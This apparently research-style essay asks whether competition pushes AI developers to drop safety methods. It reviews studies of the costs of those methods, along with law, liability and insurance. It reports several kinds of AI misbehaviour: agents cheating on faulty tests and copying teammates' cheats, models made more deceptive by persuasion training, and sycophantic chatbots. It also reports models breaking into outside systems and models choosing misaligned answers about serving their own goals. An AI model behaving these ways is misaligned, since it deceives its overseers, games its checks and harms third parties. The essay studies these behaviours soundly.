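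A government that can take a company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks can cost the company more than most safety methods do. Developers therefore have a strong reason to avoid provoking it, but they can't easily tell what might provoke it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If officials care mainly about hacking or weapons, a developer could satisfy them with filters against misuse and spend less on methods that keep the model from working against its overseers.

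American antitrust law may also discourage developers from restraining one another. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The threat of litigation makes it riskier for companies to ask what their rivals intend, which they need to know in an assurance game, though the suit doesn't prevent a company from using a costly method by itself. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

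### The proposal for shared limits

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed limits in public. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and he published OpenAI's own figures. He wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI.

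Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on all frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and to require safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

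Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make the model much better at tasks such as writing code without counting towards the limit.

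An estimate from open-weight models suggests how large this gap might be. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models with equal perplexity after the first stage of training, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time at 52 percent (range 35 to 75 percent) of the speed of the best open-weight models. If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

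Even an imperfect limit could help a costly safety method survive. A developer might skip the method to put the money and computing power it saves into a more capable model. That advantage shrinks if the developer has already reached a limit it intends to respect. In the payoff table, this lowers the 4 that a company earns when it is the only careless one.

Publishing the figures carries a risk because competitors learn more precisely where they stand. Pachocki acknowledged this but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. If no limits follow publication, that knowledge could make the race more dangerous, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

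### Which developers are free to choose

The premise is weakest for the leading American developers when they release a model. The US government has shown that it can delay a release, the EU can close its large market to them, and lawsuits by injured users may make carelessness more expensive. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would take a serious risk by removing the filters that block help with weapons and hacking.

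The same companies have much more freedom over what they do before release. Amodei is still asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments of internal training runs and for limits on using AI to build its successors, and Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait is voluntary. Whether a developer keeps a method that slows internal research, or one that looks for deception ordinary tests would miss, depends mostly on its own judgement. Many costly alignment methods are like this, and for them the premise is close to true even in the most closely watched companies.

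The argument's third premise is closer still to being true for a developer outside the United States that publishes its model's parameters. The Commerce Department can't withdraw such a model the way it withdrew Anthropic's. The European Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model's sale, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Since the argument needs only one capable developer that nobody can compel, the premise held in December 2026. But the American and European powers to block a release were only months old, and slow selection would give governments time to extend them.

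## Does leaving out safety make an AI system more capable or more successful?

The argument's fourth premise is that leaving out a safety method wins a developer money, users or power. Whether this is true depends on how the method changes the product. Some methods make a model worse at work that people pay for. Others leave that work unaffected, so a rival who skips them saves only the cost of applying them. A method can also make the model more useful, in which case a rival who skips it saves money but has a product that fewer people want.

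### A loss on tests and a gain with customers

OpenAI's InstructGPT shows that an alignment method can lower a model's test scores and still improve the product. After training on human feedback, the model did worse than plain GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. Most customers preferred InstructGPT anyway, because it did what they asked.

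According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that feedback training caused similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Their best remedy was to merge models, for instance by averaging the parameters from before and after the training, but a slight loss remained.

Developers don't need to coordinate to keep using a method like this. It makes a model do what its user intends, which is part of alignment, and users will pay for that. The selection-pressure argument is more plausible for methods whose benefits go to someone other than the user.

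### What refusal training does to reasoning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly protects other people, and it can weaken the model's reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals was short and blunt, and the other, called SafeChain, contained long written reasoning. The reasoning score is the average on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (doctoral-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). The harm score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully.

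| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding SafeChain refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding short refusals instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost harmless on this test, but they lowered its performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. The refusal training took only about ten minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance. If these were the only options, a developer selling a mathematics assistant would have a strong reason to leave refusals out.

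The same data had different effects on other models. After training on SafeChain refusals, the LIMO32B model fell from 49.5 to 41.4 percent on GPQA, yet its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. A method can evidently reduce a model's capability substantially without making it safer, so the size of the alignment tax is a poor guide to how much protection a method gives.

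Their recipe was also crude. It trained the models only on refusals, and narrow training of this kind often makes a model worse at other things. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and correct for conflicts at each step. Training moves a model's parameters in small steps, and for each step one can calculate the direction that most improves safety, *g*ₛ, and the direction that most improves reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then replace the safety direction with:

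*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩/‖*g*ᵣ‖²) × *g*ᵣ

This removes the part of the safety direction that works against reasoning. In two dimensions, suppose *g*ᵣ is (1, 0) and *g*ₛ is (−0.6, 0.8). The inner product is −0.6, so the corrected direction is (0, 0.8). A small step in that direction leaves reasoning unchanged but improves safety only 64 percent as much as the uncorrected step would. The correction partly turns a performance tax into a development tax, because the developer may need more steps to reach the same level of safety.

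Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning in the training data, so a skill missing from that data could still get worse.

In *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), safety and general ability improved together. Before the usual fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on harmful requests and ordinary problems, each analyzed in the same format by goal, relevant facts and likely consequences. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 25.4 to 4.9 percent, while the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following rose from 70.3 to 77.1 percent. But the comparison model was trained on neither kind of example, so the ordinary problems may explain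 much of the rise. A rival could train on the ordinary problems and leave out the harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues also found that their models kept most of their safety when trained further on general data alone. This finding matters more for selection because a company that built on such a model and cared only about performance would still get much of the protection without doing its own safety training. The effects of ordinary refusal training, by contrast, can fade during later training.

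Reviewers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from the evidence that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss. For refusal training, the 2026 results favour the second view. They show no loss on the tests the researchers chose, but they don't establish whether customers would notice a difference.

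### The cost of making a model less inclined to deceive

Refusals stop a model from helping a malicious user, but they do little about a model that would itself deceive its overseers or resist being shut down, which is the more central worry in alignment research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that tendency by changing a model's training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one of them, about 1 percent of the training data was synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

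They then gave the models thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45 percent of the time and the model with the extra documents 9 percent. On questions from textbooks for which the researchers had written no documents, the figures were 40 and 6 percent. A gap remained after both models had the same fine-tuning.

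The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49 to 45 percent with the documents throughout training, and to 47 percent with the documents only near the end. With documents throughout, scores fell from 66 to 55 percent on everyday physical reasoning and from 85 to 74 percent on easy science questions, while instruction following stayed at 62 percent. With documents only near the end, the science score was 83 percent and the school mathematics score was slightly above the ordinary model's, but general knowledge fell from 53 to 47 percent. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

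The extra text adds about 1 percent to the computing for training, besides the cost of writing it. A developer whose compute triples every year adds that much in less than four days. The lost performance is therefore the larger part of the tax. How much a loss of 2 to 4 points would matter for a leading model is hard to say, because these models were small and outdated by 2026 standards, and choosing an answer to a question is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

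### Removing a dangerous skill

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a far more capable model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model was getting better at hacking as training went on, partly because general training material contained information about security. Before publishing the model's parameters, the company removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

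Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed weaknesses in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, 85.7 percent. On this test, Moonshot therefore gave up its lead over DeepSeek and about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

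Moonshot wanted the model to be worse at hacking, so the 9.5 points are not an alignment tax. The tax is whatever the model lost in legitimate work, such as finding weaknesses in a customer's own software or writing code that draws on the same knowledge. Moonshot's comparison measured only hacking, so it doesn't show how large that loss was. But the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Raschka judged that no better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December. Any loss in ordinary coding was too small to put Moonshot's model behind other open-weight models.

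The protection was also small, since the model still solved four tasks in five. As Maier points out, the skill came along with broad coding data. Removing more of the skill would probably mean removing some of that data too, and the tax could then rise steeply. Developers could instead leave the knowledge in and train the model to refuse, but users of an open-weight model can undo that training, and some models barely refuse to begin with. According to the US standards agency NIST, when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

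### Does the tax grow as models improve?

A safety method that is a small disadvantage today might be a larger one with a more capable model. There is no clear sign of this for refusal training, since Sun and colleagues report avoiding a loss of capability in models of very different sizes. It seems likely for human supervision, because the people supervising a faster AI system would still work at the same speed.

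Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check a piece of an agent's work. If the agent took five hours to produce it, the check adds about 3 percent to the time. If a newer agent needs twenty minutes, the check adds 50 percent, and if it needs one minute, 1,000 percent. Hiring more reviewers reduces the wait but not the total wages for review. Checking only one piece in fifty cuts the average delay for the fastest agent to 20 percent, but leaves 98 percent of its work unchecked. Human review of every action therefore takes a growing share of total resources as agents get faster, whereas Christiano hopes for a method whose share shrinks as systems become more powerful.

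Developers can avoid much of this cost by using another program to check the reasoning that a model writes while it works. This is cheap and fast, but written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. If that continues, developers will have to choose between weaker oversight and more expensive options, such as slower models whose reasoning people can follow. The tax would then rise even though the safety standard had not changed.

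### When an audience does the selecting

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience and measured what happened to their honesty. This is roughly the reverse of what researchers have done so far, which is to add a safety method and measure what a model loses. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

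The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would beat its untrained version 50 percent of the time. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which texts were misleading.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
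| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, for example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. The gains in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

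The experiment's best-known figures seem more dramatic. El and Zou's summary pairs a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, which was an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods.

In sales, most of the improvement must have come from something other than deception, such as better writing. Only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's pitches were misleading. An ordinary pitch wins half the time, so even if every misleading pitch had won, they would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points by which the model beat its untrained version. On social media, the same calculation attributes at most 2.4 of Qwen's 7.5-point gain to disinformation, and Llama gained engagement while its disinformation fell. GPT-4o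 may have missed subtler exaggeration, however. In the elections, up to 30 percent of the trained models' statements were populist, so rhetoric could explain the whole gain.

El and Zou's result is better news for safety than their paper's title suggests. A company that wanted to could discard the few misleading pitches and keep most of its extra sales, so the alignment tax of honesty would be small. But selection in the experiment rewarded persuasion and some dishonesty came with it, which is enough to make a model less honest if nobody checks.

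### Cheating that spreads without rivalry

Bad behaviour can also spread among AI agents that aren't competing with each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

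Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Cheating also became more common without an example to copy. When lone agents were told in their instructions that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and weren't told this.

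Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and 2 when there were two warnings. In networks of 256 agents, where a planted agent cheated in every round, cheating reached 30 percent if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent if they posted warnings. Posting a warning takes almost no effort, so this safety measure has hardly any alignment tax, at least for a task where someone has already spotted the fault.

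Honesty lowered a model's score in this experiment, because passing every test required cheating. A customer who paid for passed tests and checked nothing else would consider the cheating model more productive. But a model evidently didn't have to be weak to be honest on this task. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and in October it also led every rival on the index that Willison cited. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

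These agents were teammates, so the experiments don't show that competition makes AI less safe. Imitation can remove a safety method much faster than slow growth can, and the experiments show that it can happen even when the copied behaviour fails. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

### Which kinds of unsafety win

Competition should select against unsafe behaviour that spoils the buyer's own work, provided that the buyer finds out. For example, Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can make an agent pursue a payoff it can see, such as a balance or a dashboard score, at the expense of the real task. A company that used such an agent to improve customer service might get excellent satisfaction scores even though its customers were angry. A developer who trained this habit out would have a better product, as OpenAI did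 with InstructGPT. Competition should also select against cheating on tests, although a system that cheats can win for as long as the buyer looks only at the test.

Behaviour that helps the buyer by harming someone else has a better chance of winning. A seller profits from a misleading pitch until somebody complains, and a criminal wants the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that solves 90.5 percent of the hacking tasks. These users want the alignment method removed, and making it cheaper doesn't change that. Only objections from other people or from the developer can counter that demand.

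Rare and hidden failures, such as a model deceiving its overseers only when the stakes are high, make little difference to any buyer's daily work. A developer who ignores them avoids the losses a safety method would have caused. For methods built into training, the measured losses range from nothing to a few points on a benchmark, though crude recipes lose much more. These losses have been shrinking as researchers find better recipes. A rival gains little by skipping such a method, so the fourth premise is weak for methods built into training. The premise is much stronger for methods that make a fast agent wait for a person, because the faster the agent, the more a developer gains by dropping them.

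## Do customers, courts and insurers punish unsafe AI?

If a developer sells an unsafe product, customers can leave, victims can sue, and insurers can charge more or refuse cover. If the developer expects to lose more in these ways than a safety method costs, it gains nothing by dropping the method, and the fourth premise fails.

Customers are best placed to punish the seller of an unsafe product when they suffer the harm themselves, can tell which product caused it, and can switch to another supplier. A business whose coding agent deletes its files may meet all three conditions. Someone who loses his savings to a fraudster using the same agent isn't the seller's customer, so he can't punish the seller by switching. Economists call his loss an externality because it falls on someone outside the sale and isn't reflected in the price.

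Customers also struggle to punish developers for a risk of rare disasters, even if they would be among the victims. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a more careful one has half that chance. After ten years, there is an 86 percent chance that neither has caused one, in which case customers comparing their records would see no difference.

### Damage that a company can't pay for

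Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but they can't collect more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion a year, but the shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion their company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion a year. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes them take account of at most 2 percent of the expected damage.

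A safety method that halved the risk would save the world $250 billion a year on average but save the shareholders only $5 billion. If the method cost $20 billion a year, a company that considered only its shareholders' money would refuse it, even though the world would gain more than twelve times the cost.

Still, the prospect of losing the whole company could justify a fairly expensive method. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion just before its stock-market listing in November. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026), or $68 billion a year at that rate. A method that halved a 1 percent yearly risk of losing the company would be worth $7 billion a year to shareholders, or about 10 percent of revenue. But if managers thought the risk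 was one in ten thousand, the same method would be worth only about a tenth of a percent of revenue. Managers' estimate of the risk could therefore matter as much as the legal limit on losses.

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the company's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. This isn't surprising, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but it shows that a company raising money has to count investors' losses and can largely leave out other people's.

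### What customers have put up with

Customers sometimes ask for a less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the update. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some users had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Families who later sued OpenAI blamed GPT-4o for encouraging suicide.

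These customers wanted a warm and agreeable companion, and most of them probably saw no danger. They were also a small group. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because people with free accounts couldn't choose the model. Still, a developer can evidently withdraw a model despite loud protests.

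Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had it turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The users got what they asked for, and many of the victims weren't customers, so they couldn't punish xAI by cancelling a subscription. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in mid-January. On 6 January, after the scandal had reached the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. They may have agreed to invest before the scandal broke, so this is only weak evidence that they didn't mind. The restrictions came after pressure from governments and the public, and there is little sign that xAI added them because it was losing sales.

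The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a better test, because the developers involved sell mainly to businesses, which worry about security. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models, during testing, had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer.

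OpenAI seems to have gained business customers in the same period. Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, tracks what American firms spend on AI. *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic led OpenAI by 41 percent to 39 among Ramp's customers in May, but that OpenAI was catching up by August. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) describes the same shift. Some of that spending must have come before the July disclosure. But OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter reached $10 billion, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose another 1.65 percent in October, to a new peak.

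Anthropic had a weaker summer, with revenue growing by about 45 percent over three months, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests several reasons, including disappointing models, a strong new OpenAI model, and a rule about storing customers' data. He doesn't mention the break-ins. Both companies might have grown faster without them, but any effect from customers leaving over the break-ins was too small to stand out.

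This fits the conditions for punishment described above. The victims were mostly outside organisations, not the developers' customers. Customers who were alarmed anyway had no obvious alternative, because models from both leading companies had done the same thing. Customers may react differently when an agent damages their own systems. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects lawsuits, regulation, security spending, slower deployment and lost trust to make such failures more expensive as agents get more autonomy.

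### A safeguard that customers rejected

Anthropic's rule about storing data is a rare case in which customers directly punished a safety measure. The company had required businesses using its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for a time, so that it could look for misuse. Many businesses handle information that they can't let a supplier store. In August 2026 OpenAI promised approved business customers that they could use its best models without this storage. It also previewed a system for spotting misuse spread over many requests without anyone at OpenAI reading them.

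On 1 September Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the replacement, which the company developed with more than 100 customers. The records now go into cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's misuse detection works from there. Until this system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with no records stored. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November businesses could keep the records on their own servers.

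The rule protected customers as well as outsiders. Attackers sometimes steal a company's login details and use its account, which Anthropic says is hard to detect without monitoring. Customers still preferred privacy, because the loss of privacy was obvious to them every day, while the protection mattered only if someone attacked them.

The case supports the weak form of the selection-pressure argument better than the strong form. Competition led to the removal of an unpopular safeguard within weeks of a rival's offer, which left a gap in protection of some months for eligible customers. It also pushed both companies to develop safeguards that customers would accept. If the new system detects misuse about as well as the old one, competition has lowered the alignment tax and kept the protection in place. If it detects much less, customers have gained privacy but lost safety, and they can't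 tell how much.

### Is Anthropic a counterexample?

Anthropic is the leading developer best known for its concern about safety. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and well above OpenAI's. This is evidence against the view that a cautious reputation ruins a developer.

Anthropic would be a counterexample to the selection-pressure argument only if it had a larger alignment tax than its rivals, which is hard to establish. Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus understates what it would give up for safety, because it wants to look normal to investors. He also notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. City AM quotes Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself, who gives commercial pressure as one reason developers keep going despite believing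 that their technology could cause human extinction.

Anthropic may also benefit commercially from its caution. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with critics who regard the company's warnings about its models as marketing. Even sincere warnings could work as marketing, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers that the model is powerful. Part of the apparent cost of caution would then be serving as advertising.

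Even a large tax would be hard to detect at this rate of growth. In the earlier example, spending 5 percent of revenue on safety produced a growth gap *d* of about 0.04 a year. On the same scale, Anthropic's revenue grew by 2.5 in a year. Growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to safety, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss. Anthropic's success does show that a developer can spend something on safety and still reach the front of the market.

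### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families sued over chatbots before state governments did. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had talked to before he killed himself. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025, and the company now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

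Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight complaints, though filed separately, share lawyers and long identical passages. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas sued the company and its chief executive in the same month, alleging that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

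The states are following a strategy that won a $942 million settlement from Meta over teenagers' use of social media. A settlement of that size would take about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue for a quarter, or a little over 2 percent for a year. A developer might well spend that much on protections for teenagers to avoid another settlement, especially if the states also demanded changes to the product. But these cases concern harm that parents and prosecutors can trace to particular conversations, so they give a developer much less reason to pay for a method that prevents a model from deceiving its overseers.

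Consumer-protection law also punishes a company for misleading people about safety. A company can reduce that risk by making the product safer or, usually more cheaply, by promising less.

California's attorney general has tried a broader approach. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the November suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health, and courts can order a defendant to stop one. If judges accept this theory for AI, the state could act for people who never used ChatGPT, and perhaps before a disaster. The case is weeks old, and OpenAI will surely dispute that a risk from future models is a nuisance now.

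### Making developers pay for near misses

None of these suits gets around the problem of damage that a company can't pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to do so. Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. He suggests charging companies for that risk in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that is evidence a larger one was possible, the court would add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, to reflect the risk of catastrophe.

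One simple way to set the payment is to divide the expected yearly harm from a catastrophe by the yearly chance of a near miss. Suppose a developer's systems have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If the chance of a near miss is 5 percent a year, each near miss should add $10 billion to the damages. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that, and it would have a reason to spend up to $500 million a year to remove the risk. Without the extra damages, its shareholders would have a reason to spend only $10 million a year, because they can lose no more than the company's value.

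For the company in the earlier example, with its 1 percent risk, the same calculation gives $10 trillion for each near miss, ten times what the company is worth. Even if a near miss happened every second year, the payment would still take everything the company is worth. The proposal therefore works best for catastrophes that are unlikely or preceded by frequent near misses. For larger risks, it would still strengthen the incentive to be careful, but it couldn't make the developer take account of all the harm.

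Other parts of Weil's proposal could help. Harvard College's (2026) notice for his February talk mentions strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Developers would also have to carry insurance, and the required amount would rise with the dangerous abilities of their models. Victims could then collect from the insurer as well as the developer, and the insurer would risk its own money.

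Developers might respond by preventing the near misses and ignoring the catastrophe. In the example with the $10 billion payments, a filter that stopped every near miss would save the developer the full $500 million a year, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil concedes this problem in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He answers that the size of the payment should depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of near miss reduces the catastrophic risk. A court would therefore have to judge whether, say, an agent that broke out of a test environment had the same underlying fault as an agent that might one day seize control of important systems. A jury would have to quantify its answer, even though researchers disagree about such questions.

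American courts have never used punitive damages in this way. They normally reserve such damages for especially bad conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the near miss had caused $100 million in harm, a $10 billion award would be a hundred times the compensation. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Weil argues that judges could adapt existing doctrine. A legislature could also change the rules, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby against the change.

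In a blog post for LawAI, Weil names two kinds of risk that liability handles badly. The first is a catastrophe with no near misses before it, such as one caused by a model that behaves well until it can succeed at taking power. Courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the extra damages. The second is harm from the race between developers. If one developer advances the frontier and its rivals respond by taking less care, a court can't sensibly make the first developer pay for what the rivals do.

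### What insurers have done so far

If insurers charged careless developers more than careful ones, all developers would have a reason to use a safety method. So far, many insurers are choosing not to cover AI at all. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI by default, because nothing in them excluded it. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts most of the standard forms for general liability in the United States introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" a system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the new exclusions.

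Insurers have good reasons to be wary. They usually rely on many separate accidents averaging out, but one faulty model can make the same mistake for thousands of customers at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire production run of defective goods. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices.

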